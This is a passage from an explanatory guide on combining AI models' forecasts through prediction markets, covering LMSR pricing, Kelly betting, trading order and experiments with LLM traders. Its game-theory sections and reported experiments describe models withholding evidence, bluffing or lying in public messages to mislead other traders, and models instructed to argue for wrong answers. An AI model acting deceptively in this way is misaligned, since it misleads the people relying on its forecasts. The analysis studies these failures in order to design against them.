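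The same multiplication gives a guarantee. Let the log loss of a forecast be minus its logarithmic score. Let L be the market's total log loss over all questions and Lᵢ the total for model i. If model i starts with a share wᵢ of the wealth, its final share is wᵢ × exp(L − Lᵢ). No share can exceed 1, so

L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ)

With ten equally rich models, the market's total log loss therefore exceeds the best model's by at most ln 10, or 2.3, however many questions there are. In the two-drug example, the market's loss is 0.73 and model A's is 0.33. The gap of 0.41 is within the limit of ln 2, or 0.69.

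The guarantee needs no assumptions about how the outcomes arise, but it is weak at first. A gap of 2.3 spread over 20 questions is about the same as forecasting 0.71 instead of 0.80 for each event that happens. The guarantee is also relative only to the best single model, and a good combination of several models might do much better.

A model's wealth depends on its past success, so wealth doesn't show which model has special evidence today. If the five models in the hospital group's first example are equally rich Kelly bettors, the price is the simple average of their forecasts, 0.82, even though only the fifth model has found the registry entry.

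Beygelzimer and colleagues describe a variant called fractional Kelly betting that can help. A model stakes only a fraction λ of the Kelly amount, which is equivalent to a full Kelly bet with the belief λp + (1 − λ)π. A low λ therefore puts most of the weight on the price π rather than the model's own belief p. The price becomes an average of the models' beliefs, weighted by wealth times λ. If the four ordinary models use λ = 0.2 and the fifth uses 1, the price is 0.86.

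Deferring to others is often wise. Beygelzimer and colleagues cite a sports forecasting contest in which the plain average of the forecasts beat 99.7 per cent of participants. But the variant helps only if models can tell when their evidence is unusual.

Over a long series, wealth may also become too concentrated. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes the theory for language models that bet against one another in a shared pool. The difference between the growth rates of two agents' wealth should equal the difference in how much information they have, so the best-informed agent ends up with most of the money. If that agent is only slightly better than the others, market prices eventually stop reflecting evidence that only the others have. The organiser can top up small budgets from time to time, but this also gives weak models some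 influence again.

### What changes with an LMSR

In an LMSR, models trade one after another at moving prices, so the price is no longer the wealth-weighted average. The proof of the 2.3 limit also holds only if the traders' total wealth stays fixed, but the organiser's subsidy adds money to the market.

Budgets still provide a weaker guarantee by limiting how much a model's trades can worsen the forecasts. A model's profit on a question is b times the amount by which its trade reduced the log loss. If it starts with a budget B and cannot go into debt, its losses cannot exceed B plus its earlier winnings. Its trades can therefore raise the total log loss over all questions by at most B/b. With B = 50 and b = 100, that is 0.5. *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* proves this limit and shows that a trader whose belief differs from the price expects its budget to grow.

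That expectation is based on the trader's own belief, so an overconfident model also expects to get richer. As a model's wealth grows, the last-trader problem can return. In the earlier LMSR example, model A would stop at about 0.60 as a Kelly bettor with a wealth of 100. With a wealth of 1,000, it would move the price to 0.68, close to its belief of 0.70. As the models get richer, the organiser should cap their budgets or raise b, though raising b also increases the organiser's maximum loss.

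### Turning a forecast into an order

A model with a good forecast still has to decide how many contracts to buy. In an LMSR, the organiser's program can calculate this for the model, since moving the price from π to a forecast p takes b × (log-odds of p − log-odds of π) approval contracts. If the full order costs more than the model's budget, the program trades as much as the budget allows.

On an order book, the forecast does not determine the order in the same way. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, propose a rule for any kind of market. Choose a proper scoring rule, take the slopes of its penalty α at the forecast, and subtract the slopes at the price. For the logarithmic rule, this gives the LMSR order above. For the Brier rule, it gives an order proportional to p − π. They prove that the expected profit is

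(forecast's expected score − price's expected score) + divergence − price impact

The divergence measures how far the price is from the forecast. Price impact is the extra cost of the price moving during the trade. If the divergence is at least as large as the price impact, a model that trades on a forecast more accurate than the price makes money on average.

In an automated market maker, a model's profit depends only on accuracy. On a busy exchange, a model's orders may barely move the price, so it can make money with forecasts that are less accurate than the price. Suppose the price is 0.60, the right probability is 0.65 and a model's forecast is 0.80. In a logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) market with the liquidity parameter b set to 100, the model would buy 98.1 contracts, which would move the price to 0.80, and its expected loss would be 5.6. If it bought the same number of contracts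 at a fixed price of 0.60, its expected profit would be 4.9, because the right probability is above the price it paid.

This explains a result from the 2025 training experiment. The best version of the trained model had a Brier penalty of 0.190 on 1,265 questions, compared with 0.151 for Polymarket's prices. Yet it made a $52 profit in a simulation that traded one contract per question at close to the quoted price. It would have lost money in a quadratic market maker opened at Polymarket's prices if it had moved each price to its own forecast. An organiser should therefore not choose models for an automated market by their profits on an exchange.

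Gu and colleagues also cover the gap between buying and selling prices. A model has no reason to trade when its belief lies inside this gap. Otherwise, it should calculate its order from the price it would actually pay.

They tested their rule on 94,453 forecasts by 18 models, assuming no price impact. With orders based on the Brier rule, Claude Fable 5 earned a simulated return of 29.0 per cent, of which 12.3 points came from accuracy and 16.7 from divergence. One version of GPT-5.5 forecast worse than the market and still earned 16.8 per cent. Full Kelly betting lost almost the entire stake for four of the five leading entries they compared in detail, and multiplied it more than tenfold for the fifth. A Kelly bettor stakes heavily whenever it is confident, so a few badly overconfident forecasts can ruin it. If budgets carry over, an organiser who wants Kelly betting should use a small fraction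 of the full stake until a model's calibration is known.

In a live trial, Gu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 a $200 account on Kalshi for 26 days. The account ended with $360.67, an 80 per cent return, but the return falls to 24 per cent without the three best and three worst trades. Kalshi filled only 236 of the model's 396 orders.

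## Ordering the trades so that models do not withhold or mislead

The proof that a single trade is honest assumes a myopic model. A strategic model also takes into account the price at its next turn, which it can influence because the other models learn from its trades. A second turn matters more the harder a model pursues profit.

### A model that gains by waiting

Suppose the regulator will approve the drug only if the trial data hold up and the factory passes its inspection. The two conditions are independent, and each has a probability of 0.5. Model A knows whether the data hold up, and model B knows whether the factory passes. Each finding is a bit, 1 for good news and 0 for bad. An LMSR with b = 100 opens at 0.25. Both models know that A trades first, B second and A third.

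Suppose A trades honestly at its first turn. If its bit is 0, the regulator will refuse the drug, so A moves the price to 0 and earns 100 ln(1/0.75) = 28.8. (An LMSR price never quite reaches 0 or 1, so these figures are limits.) If its bit is 1, A moves the price to 0.50, for an expected profit of 14.4. B then combines A's finding with its own and moves the price to 0 or 1, which leaves A nothing to earn at its second turn.

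If A waits, B trades on its own bit. If B holds a 0, it moves the price to 0 and A earns nothing. If B holds a 1, it moves the price to 0.50. A then knows both bits, so it moves the price to 0 or 1 and earns 100 ln 2 = 69.3. B holds a 1 half the time, so waiting earns A 34.7 on average.

| A's bit | Expected profit from trading at once | Expected profit from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.8 | 34.7 |
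| 1 | 14.4 | 34.7 |
| Average | 21.6 | 34.7 |

A prefers to wait whichever bit it holds, so B is right to read nothing into A's silence.

A might still do better with some other opening trade. To check, suppose that A moves the price to r, and that B replies by moving it to 3r/(1 + 2r) if it holds a 1 and to 0 if it holds a 0. This reply comes from a formula that Gao, Zhang and Chen (2013), in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, use for markets of this kind. A's expected profit over both turns is then

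50 ln((1 − r)(1 + 2r)/0.5625)

for either bit. It is highest at r = 0.25, where A leaves the price alone, and its value there is 34.7. Waiting is therefore part of an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no trader can gain by changing its own.

The organiser pays 56.2 on average whether A waits or not, and the closing price is correct in both cases. Waiting raises A's share from 21.6 to 34.7 and lowers B's from 34.7 to 21.6. It also makes the price less useful before the close, because the price does not reflect the trial data until A's second turn. A hospital group that orders before then does so without A's finding.

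### Withholding and bluffing

A model can withhold its evidence by waiting, without making a misleading trade. It can also bluff by trading against its evidence, so that others make mistakes it can profit from later.

Suppose A holds a 0 and B expects A to be honest. A moves the price from 0.25 to 0.50, as if the data had held up. A will lose 40.5 on this trade, because the regulator is certain to refuse. But if B holds a 1, it now thinks approval is certain. If B then moves the price to 0.99, A can move it back to nearly 0 and earn about 460. B holds a 1 half the time, so after the initial loss the bluff earns about 190 on average, compared with 28.8 from trading honestly. Honest trading by A therefore cannot be an equilibrium.

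A more careful B makes bluffing much less profitable. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, analyse this two-bit game with the restriction that A must start by either trading honestly or acting as if it held a 1. In the equilibrium they find, an A that holds a 0 bluffs one time in three. When B holds a 1 and sees a price of 0.50, it allows for a possible bluff and moves the price only to 0.75. The bluff always loses 40.5 at first and then wins 138.6 half the time, averaging 28.8, the same as honest trading. Waiting would earn 34.7, but the restriction rules it out.

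Without that restriction, equilibrium further limits misleading trades. Gao and colleagues use a consistency condition for games with three trades, which requires the price A leaves to equal the probability of the event given everything that price reveals. If it did not, B could profit by correcting the price, and this profit would come out of A's share. The restricted game violates the condition, since approval follows only 37.5 per cent of the time when A moves the price to 0.50. In an unrestricted equilibrium, strategic trading can make the price less informative, but not biased. This protection depends on B understanding A's strategy, and B can be badly misled if it takes A's trades at face value.

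### When trading early pays

With other kinds of evidence, a model does best to trade honestly at once. In the earlier example of the news and the trial registry, the market opens at 0.50 and each source alone justifies a probability of 0.80. Suppose each source points the right way 80 per cent of the time, and that their errors are independent. Model A has read the registry and model B the news. With b = 100 and the same order of trading, A's expected profits are:

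| A's first move | Expected profit |
|---|---|
| Trade honestly | 19.3 |
| Wait | 12.6 |
| Trade as if the registry had pointed the other way, with a trusting B | −7.9 |

If model A waits, model B's trade will usually have moved the price in the direction A's evidence points, leaving A less to correct. Bluffing fails because A's false trade only partly offsets B's own evidence, so A loses more on that trade than it recovers afterwards.

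Chen and colleagues prove general results for two kinds of evidence. In the first, the pieces of evidence are independent once the outcome is fixed. Their example is a batch of products made from either good or poor materials. One product in a hundred breaks in its first month if the materials are good, and one in ten if they are poor. Each buyer knows only whether their own product broke. With this kind of evidence, an LMSR with a fixed number of turns has only one equilibrium, in which every trader trades honestly at its first opportunity. This holds for any number of traders, as long as every possible finding is informative and different findings lead to different beliefs.

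In the second kind, the pieces of evidence are independent of one another before anyone knows the outcome, and together they help determine it. Votes in an election are an example. In this case, honest trading is not an equilibrium if any trader has more than one turn. The proof assumes that each trader's finding matters whatever the others have found. The factory example does not meet this condition, because bad trial data make the inspection irrelevant, but honest trading is still not an equilibrium there because A can profit by bluffing.

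The direction of cause and effect helps show which kind of evidence the models have. *The Structure of Signals* (2012) uses diagrams of cause and effect to explain the results of Chen and colleagues. Models should do better by trading early if a hidden fact produces the evidence, as poor materials produce breakages, and by waiting if separate facts combine to produce the outcome.

The delay can last for most of the market. Gao and colleagues find every equilibrium for traders with independent evidence when the order of trading is fixed and known. In these equilibria, each trader except the first to finish reveals nothing until the trader who finishes just before it has taken its last turn. If five models take ten turns each in rotation, their last turns are trades 46 to 50, so in the worst equilibrium the price stays at its opening value for the first 45 trades.

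Letting the models choose when to trade would not remove this problem. Gao and colleagues expect them all to wait for the final slots, where the result would depend on how the program handles simultaneous orders. They also cite a laboratory experiment by Jian and Sami, which confirmed the theory's predictions when the human participants knew the trading order in advance.

### Substitutes and complements

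In *Informational Substitutes*, Chen and Waggoner (2017) extend these results beyond the two kinds of independence. Pieces of evidence are substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already has the others, and complements if each is worth more. The registry and the news are substitutes, while the trial data and the factory inspection are complements.

For the logarithmic rule, mutual information measures this value. It is the average amount by which a piece of evidence reduces uncertainty about the outcome. Let I(A; W) be the mutual information between A's evidence and the outcome W, and let I(A; W | B) be the same quantity for someone who already knows B's evidence. When A chooses between revealing everything at once and waiting for an honest B, it compares

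b × I(A; W) with b × I(A; W | B)

In the factory example, these are 21.6 and 34.7, so A waits. In the registry example, they are 19.3 and 12.6, so A trades immediately. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) uses this comparison to give a short proof of the results for markets in which A trades, then B, then A again.

Chen and Waggoner prove that in every equilibrium, traders rush to reveal their evidence if it consists of substitutes and delay as long as possible if it consists of complements. Both results require strict, strong forms of these definitions, which also cover partial or deliberately blurred versions of a trader's evidence, and require that traders can work out one another's evidence from honest trades. The converses also hold. For example, if the evidence does not consist of strong substitutes, then for some division of it among traders and some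 order of trading, immediate honesty is not an equilibrium.

When models have read the same articles, their information is the most extreme kind of substitute. Only the first model to trade on it profits, so the models race to trade. This gives the organiser an early price, but it also rewards reading quickly over reading carefully.

One model can hold both kinds of evidence. Chen and Waggoner give an example in which two traders both know the answer to one question, and each knows half of what is needed to answer another. Each would want to trade first on the question they can both answer and last on the other. There is less theory about evidence that mixes the two kinds within a single question. *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (2020) notes that even giving B a second turn, so that the order is A, B, A, B, might require new methods of analysis.

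Changing the pricing rule can help in special cases, since whether pieces of evidence are substitutes depends partly on the rule. Independent pieces of evidence are always complements under the logarithmic and quadratic rules. Chen and Waggoner describe a different rule, under which information has no value unless it raises the probability above 0.75. They apply it to an event that happens if at least one of two fair bits is 1. Each bit alone is worth 1/8 and both together are worth 3/16, less than the sum of their separate values. But they show that no general method can turn every set of evidence into substitutes. An organiser usually doesn't know in advance what evidence the models will find, so it cannot rely on the pricing rule to prevent delay.

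### When the information must come out eventually

Delay would matter less if the price were certain to reflect all the evidence eventually. In 2012 the economist Michael Ostrovsky proved that it will for a class of contracts called separable securities. If the traders are rational, the price of such a contract comes to reflect all their information in every equilibrium, whether they are myopic or strategic. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) describes the theorem and applies it to markets among language models.

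A contract is separable if the market can never settle at an uninformative price, whatever the traders' starting beliefs. The market could settle at such a price only if every trader's expected payout equaled it while the payout was still uncertain. At any other price, at least one trader can expect to profit by trading.

The approval contract in the factory example is separable. A model that holds a 0 expects a payout of 0, so it is satisfied only with a price of 0. If the price is 0 and every trader is satisfied with it, approval must be impossible. If no model could hold a 0, approval would be certain. The payout is known in both cases. A's incentive to wait therefore delays the information in this market but doesn't keep it out permanently.

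A contract that pays 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1 is not separable. Suppose two drug companies must each choose between two packaging standards, and the contract pays 1 if they choose differently. Model A is given the first company's choice and model B is given the second's. If each choice was equally likely, each model still estimates a 0.5 probability that the contract pays. At a price of 0.50, neither can expect to profit from trading, although their combined information determines the payoff. Both models are honest, and a larger subsidy would not help because their estimates already equal the price.

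This failure depends on the exact starting beliefs. If each company had a 60 per cent chance of choosing the first standard, the contract would open at 0.48. A would then move it to 0.40 or 0.60, depending on what it knew, and B could work out the answer. But a separable contract must work for all starting beliefs, and this one fails when the choices are equally likely. The organiser can fix this by adding a contract on each company's choice. A can then trade on what it knows about the first company, and B can use the resulting price to answer the original question. A may still prefer to wait until B has traded.

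Ostrovsky's theorem doesn't establish how long aggregation takes. Chen and colleagues prove that when traders have independent evidence, each finding always matters, and there is no last turn, no equilibrium reveals all the evidence after a finite number of trades. A price that would eventually be right may still be wrong on the day the hospital group has to place its order. Gao and colleagues add that nobody had proved that an equilibrium always exists in markets with unlimited trading, so Ostrovsky's theorem describes any equilibrium that exists but doesn't guarantee that there is one.

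The theorem also assumes that traders can reason about one another without limit. In the factory example, B has to infer A's finding from a price of 0.50. If A might bluff, B must also consider what A expects B to infer. Galanis found that groups of language models struggled when a question required more than two levels of such reasoning, even though all the contracts were separable. Telling the models to be strategic did not measurably change the price's accuracy.

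### Changing who trades when

The simplest remedy is to give each model one turn, so that the one-trade proof applies again. In the factory example, A moves the price to 0 or 0.50 and B then moves it to the correct value.

The organiser has to set the order of trades. Chen and colleagues prove that when models hold independent evidence, a model allowed to choose will let the other go first. In the factory example, going second earns 34.7 and going first earns 21.6, so a random order is fairer. The organiser should also publish every trade, because later models need to know how the price reached its current value. It must also prevent developers from colluding by entering a second model to gain a second turn.

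Giving each model only one turn leaves no chance to correct mistakes. Suppose both models hold a 1, but B ignores A's trade and leaves the price at 0.50, its own belief. With another turn, A would notice that B had not moved the price to 0, infer that the factory had passed and move the price to 1. With one turn each, the market closes at 0.50. A model also can't respond to news that arrives after its turn.

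Sealed simultaneous reports remove waiting and bluffing, because no model sees another's report before submitting its own. They also prevent the models from learning from one another. If A and B both hold a 1, both report 0.50, so the average is 0.50 even though approval is certain. To combine the reports correctly, the organiser would need to know how the findings together determine approval.

If the organiser pays for the two reports separately, it pays 43.2 on average. It could instead apply the shared scoring rule to the sealed reports in random order, and each model would still report honestly. The first model would earn 21.6 on average and the second would earn nothing. But a model with much weaker evidence than the others could expect to lose money, and might refuse to take part.

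A third remedy is to reduce the profits from later trades. Dimitrov and Sami proposed multiplying all profits and losses by a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, for each round that passes. If A's second turn falls in the second round, waiting earns it 34.7δ. An A that holds a 0 prefers to trade at once if δ is below 0.83, but an A that holds a 1 does so only if δ is below 0.41. If δ is between 0.41 and 0.83, only an A that holds a 0 would trade early. B would then take silence as a sign that A holds a 1, so an A that holds a 0 could mislead B by staying silent. Preventing the earlier bluff against a trusting B that moves the price to 0.99 would require a δ of about 0.3 or less.

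A discount can still speed up the market without making every trade honest. Suppose A and B keep taking turns, with δ = 0.5. A can secure an expected profit of 21.6 by trading honestly at once. B can also expect at least 21.6 in any equilibrium, since seeing A's first move never lowers its expected profit in this case. Together they must therefore expect at least 43.2 of the 56.2 available. Let D be the expected profit, before discounting, that remains after each has traded once. The first round pays them 56.2 − D, and later rounds can pay at most half of D, so

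56.2 − D + D/2 ≥ 43.2

and D cannot exceed about 26. At least half of the available correction therefore happens in the first round. Chen and colleagues repeat this argument over successive groups of rounds to prove that the remaining error shrinks exponentially. They also show that discounting does no harm when evidence is independent given the outcome, because immediate honesty remains the only equilibrium.

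In an LMSR, discounting is equivalent to multiplying b by δ after each round while holding the price fixed. The organiser's worst-case loss does not increase, but models earn less for late evidence. In the earlier example, a model needed b = 378 to cover a research cost of 2. If it found its evidence in the second round with δ = 0.5, the market would have to open with b = 756. Discounting also shrinks losses, so a model with an outside reason to distort the price can do so more cheaply near the end.

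A random closing time has a similar effect on incentives. If the market has a probability h of closing before A's second turn, waiting earns 34.7(1 − h) on average. If A holds a 1, it prefers to trade at once only if h is above about 0.58. Unlike under discounting, late evidence earns its full reward if the market stays open. But a closing probability that high would often shut out models that had only just found their evidence. If A waits anyway and the market closes, its finding never reaches the price, whereas a discount only reduces the reward for late evidence.

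The organiser can start a fresh copy of an AI model for each turn, with no memory of earlier turns, which would be hard to do with people. This is less effective than it seems, because neither waiting nor bluffing requires memory. A copy that knows it is taking the first of two turns can leave the price alone, and a later copy with the same evidence will then trade. If a developer trains the model on its total profit across turns, the model can learn this pattern without remembering any particular market. To make the copies myopic, the organiser or developer has to reward each copy only for its own trade. Telling them nothing about later turns also helps.

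Fresh copies can also count the same evidence twice. In the registry example, A's first copy moves the price from 0.50 to 0.80. If nobody else trades, a second copy may read the same registry entry, assume that the price reflects other models' evidence, and move it to 0.94. The organiser can prevent this by telling each copy which earlier trades used its evidence. It should also save the results of long searches so that later copies do not repeat them.

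For the hospital group, giving each model one turn in random order is the best starting point if the models can finish their research before trading begins. If important news is likely to arrive while the market is open, the models need more turns. The group should then use fresh copies of the models, reward each copy only for its own trade, and show it the full history of trades.

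## Choosing the models and testing whether the price combines what they know

A market price can beat the best single model by combining evidence that different models hold and by averaging out mistakes that they make independently. A good pricing rule and a sensible order of trading make both possible, but they can't make one model understand another's trades or make two models err differently. Two experiments from 2026 test these two effects separately.

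### Reading evidence from a price

Galanis ran markets in which three AI traders each had part of the information that determined a contract's payout. The contract paid 1 if a company's profits exceeded a target. Whether they did depended on whether sales had passed 1 million in countries A, B and C. Sales in each country had an independent 50% chance of passing that mark. The traders knew these rules, and their combined information was always enough to work out the payout.

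Each trader started with £1,000. They took turns in a fixed order, one per round, for three, six or nine rounds in an LMSR with b = 100. The prompt listed how far orders of various sizes would move the price, so the models did not have to calculate this. Galanis used eight models, ranging from a small open Gemma model to GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and grouped them into eight teams of identical copies and four mixed teams. The teams traded in 1,772 markets in January 2026.

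The markets came in four versions. Sales passed 1 million in all three countries in every version except the medium one, where sales in country C did not. The ideal prices are the prices that would result if each trader moved the price to its own belief and everyone knew that all traders did this.

| Version | Contract pays 1 if | Each trader knows | Ideal price after trades 1, 2 and 3 | Median closing price of the correct contract |
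|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two countries succeed | One country's result | 0.75, 1, 1 | Almost 1 |
| Medium | All three succeed | One country's result | 0.25, 0.50, 0 | Almost 1 |
| Hard | All three succeed | One country's result | 0.25, 0.50, 1 | 0.73 |
| Hardest | Exactly two succeed | Two countries' results | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 |

In the easy version, the second trader only has to infer from a price of 0.75 that country A succeeded. In the hardest version, the traders have to learn from a price that doesn't move. Trader 1 sees that B and C succeeded, so the contract pays only if A failed, and the right price is 0.50. If B and C had both failed, trader 1 would have set the price to 0, so the others learn that at least one of the two succeeded. Trader 2 sees that A and C succeeded and leaves the price at 0.50. If C had failed, trader 2 would have known the answer and moved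 the price to 0 or 1. Trader 3 can infer from this that C succeeded, and it has seen that A and B did too, so it moves the price to 0.

All four contracts are separable, so rational traders should reach the right price in every version. The models reached it reliably only when the reasoning was short. Galanis compares the result with laboratory experiments in which most people take no more than two steps of reasoning about what others know.

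The medians also obscure the many markets that did very badly. Averaged over all the markets, the closing price had a Brier penalty of 0.266, barely better than the 0.274 of the opening price, which reflected no evidence. The average trader lost £46, although ideal trading would have earned £25. An organiser can treat its own profit as a warning sign, because an LMSR pays traders for improving the forecast's logarithmic score. If the organiser makes money over many markets, the traders are making the forecast worse on that score.

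One transcript from an easy market shows how this can happen. Trader 1 correctly worked out that the contract had a 0.75 chance of paying. It then bought 534 contracts, which it expected to move the price to about 0.995, and wrote that this was "still below my true belief". The purchase had an expected loss of about £65, while buying only until the price reached 0.75 would have had an expected profit of £13. The next two traders bought 500 contracts each. Because the contract paid 1, these bad trades would pass a test that checked only the price.

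### What did not help

Galanis varied four features of the market: whether the traders could post public messages, whether the prompt told them to plan over all their trades, how many rounds they had, and whether the price opened at 0.30, 0.50 or 0.70. None had a measurable effect on average accuracy. The experiment was large enough to detect a fairly small effect of messages, but it could not rule out a modest effect of the instruction to plan ahead. In the hardest version, however, the worst markets ended further from the truth if they had opened closer to it.

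In another 1,728 markets, the prompt summarised the findings of the earlier ones, including which trading positions had been most profitable. This feedback did not improve accuracy either, and the traders became more secretive.

The traders' secrecy may explain why their messages had so little effect. Their private notes averaged 84 words and their public messages 40. Galanis had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each public message revealed the trader's evidence, withheld it or lied about it. Traders were most guarded in the first round and more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9, after which a market could end.

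That timing makes little sense in a nine-round market, where round 6 is nobody's last turn. The first trader's last turn is in round 7 and the second's is in round 8. Honesty can't reduce their profits by then, but neither became more open. The third trader always acted in rounds 3, 6 and 9, so the pattern might reflect its position more than the round numbers. Either way, the traders were not planning around their own last turns. Models like these are unlikely to deliberately use the waiting strategies described earlier, but by staying silent they still keep evidence from the other traders.

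### What stronger models changed

In the January markets, teams with higher scores on a general index of AI capability made fewer extreme errors, but their typical market was no more accurate. A trader's profit rose with its own score and fell as the average score of its group rose. High profits may therefore show only that a model traded against weaker ones.

In April 2026, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table classifies the markets by their final prices. "Right" means within 0.1 of the contract's true value, "undecided" within 0.1 of 0.50, and "confidently wrong" more than 0.9 from the true value. The remaining markets ended between these ranges.

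| Version | Models | Right | Undecided | Confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | January | 68.5% | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| Easy | April | 80.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Medium | January | 69.3% | 4.6% | 15.2% |
| Medium | April | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Hard | January | 44.0% | 8.3% | 26.4% |
| Hard | April | 51.4% | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Hardest | January | 18.7% | 37.6% | 30.3% |
| Hardest | April | 16.7% | 66.0% | 10.4% |

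In the hardest version, the newer models replaced confident errors with hedging but didn't find the answer more often. Hedging does less damage, since a hospital group that sees a price of 0.50 will at least avoid committing to one plan. But the group can't tell whether the evidence is balanced or the models have failed to combine it.

Choosing better contracts might help more than using better models. Galanis's traders could bet only on the final question. Contracts on each country's sales, as in the earlier packaging standards example, would have let them trade directly on what they knew.

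### How many independent forecasters a group is worth

In the second experiment, the traders had no private evidence, so the market could improve on a single model only by averaging out mistakes. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, trade in an LMSR with b = 100. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, each with one right and one wrong answer.

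The copies traded in random order for three rounds per question. Each copy named an answer and stated its confidence in it. If that confidence exceeded the answer's price, a program spent a fraction of the copy's money equal to the difference betting on that answer. Each copy started with $100 and carried its balance from one question to the next over 50 questions.

The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70, so they mostly failed on the same questions. The ten-copy market chose the right answer 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for one copy alone. The market's figure has a margin of error of 5.2 points, and other runs with ten honest copies scored 68.0 and 70.4 per cent, so the results don't show that the market was worse than one copy. But there is no sign that the other nine copies added anything. Markets with 5, 20 and 40 copies did no better.

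A short calculation shows why. Suppose N forecasters have errors that average zero, each with variance σ², and every pair's errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

(1/N²) × (Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²) = σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N

With M independent forecasters, it would be σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters:

M = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

As N grows, M approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

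| Error correlation | 5 forecasters are worth | 10 are worth | Any number is worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the limits on this number tend to be very low.

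Begin and colleagues acknowledge that the formula describes a plain average, not an LMSR price. It also covers only the part of the error that varies between questions. If every model overstates the chance of approval by 0.05, the average does too, however many models there are. The formula also does not apply when the models hold separate pieces of evidence, since the right answer can then be more extreme than any single forecast.

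Begin and colleagues list other limits. They tested only questions with two answers and no model larger than 70 billion parameters. Questions about common misconceptions may produce more shared errors than forecasting questions would. The copies nearly always stated a confidence of 0.9 or more, however accurate they were. The betting rule was also not the most profitable one for an LMSR.

The experiment also compared the market with a debate, in which the models read one another's arguments before giving a final answer. Some of the models had instructions to support the wrong answer.

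| Honest and dishonest models | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 and 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 and 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 and 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

Debate did better unless most of the models were dishonest. (The market figure in the first row matches the one Begin and colleagues report for ten honest copies, so one of the two may be a mistake.) An organiser who invites five models from reputable developers is in a situation closer to the top rows of this table than the bottom ones. But none of these models had private evidence, and a market should have its greatest advantage when models do.

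With two honest models and eight dishonest ones, accuracy rose to 77.2 per cent when a program cancelled the dishonest models' bets if the right answer's price was above 0.65. The researchers wrote this rule, so the result doesn't show that a dishonest model would choose not to bet, although Begin and colleagues describe it as the market deterring attackers.

### Why models make the same mistakes

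Buying from several developers reduces the problem less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from random guessing. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

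Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and architectures. An organiser who invites the five models at the top of a ranking will therefore tend to get five similar ones. Models from different companies can also make nearly all the same errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

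Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar pattern in nine models from seven families. The models judged how one sentence relates to another, and the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. Their average error correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Five models were already equivalent to almost 2.0. A majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time and the best single model 71.8 per cent. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli identified the best model from the same questions, so these results overstate how well an organiser would do by choosing one model in advance.

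Such correlations could arise only because some questions are hard for every model. To check this, Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions of similar difficulty, as measured by how much people disagreed about them. The average correlation fell to 0.06, so difficulty measured this way explains little of the original correlation.

Begin and colleagues trace part of the similarity to preference training, which teaches a model to give answers that people, or a program standing in for them, rate highly. They compared versions of the open model Tulu 3 from before and after this training. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter model. The rise was larger in a third pair of models, from 0.18 to 0.64, but the earlier model in that pair was right only 54 per cent of the time, and a model that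 is close to guessing will have weakly correlated errors for that reason alone.

This evidence doesn't justify avoiding preference-trained models. Preference training makes extra copies of a model less useful, but it also improves each copy, and it raised the larger Tulu model's accuracy from 67.9 to 78.1 per cent.

### Choosing models that differ

Begin and colleagues tested several ways to make a group more diverse, and using different model families worked best. Across four small models from different developers, the correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.40 are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, compared with 1.4 at a correlation of 0.68. Begin and colleagues give no accuracy figure for a market with mixed families, so mixing families is likely to improve the price but has not been shown to do so.

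Giving ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy was 73.2 per cent with roles and 70.4 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Roles cost almost nothing, so they are worth trying when the organiser has only one good model. Making each copy's answers more random also lowered the correlation, but too much randomness reduced accuracy.

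Diversity has to be weighed against accuracy. For a plain average of forecasts, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use a standard identity:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from their average

If two models forecast 0.6 and 0.8 and the event happens, their squared errors average 0.10. Each forecast is 0.1 from the mean of 0.7, so the disagreement term is 0.01 and the mean forecast has a squared error of 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09. Adding a model that answers at random would increase the disagreement term, but it would usually increase the models' average squared error by more.

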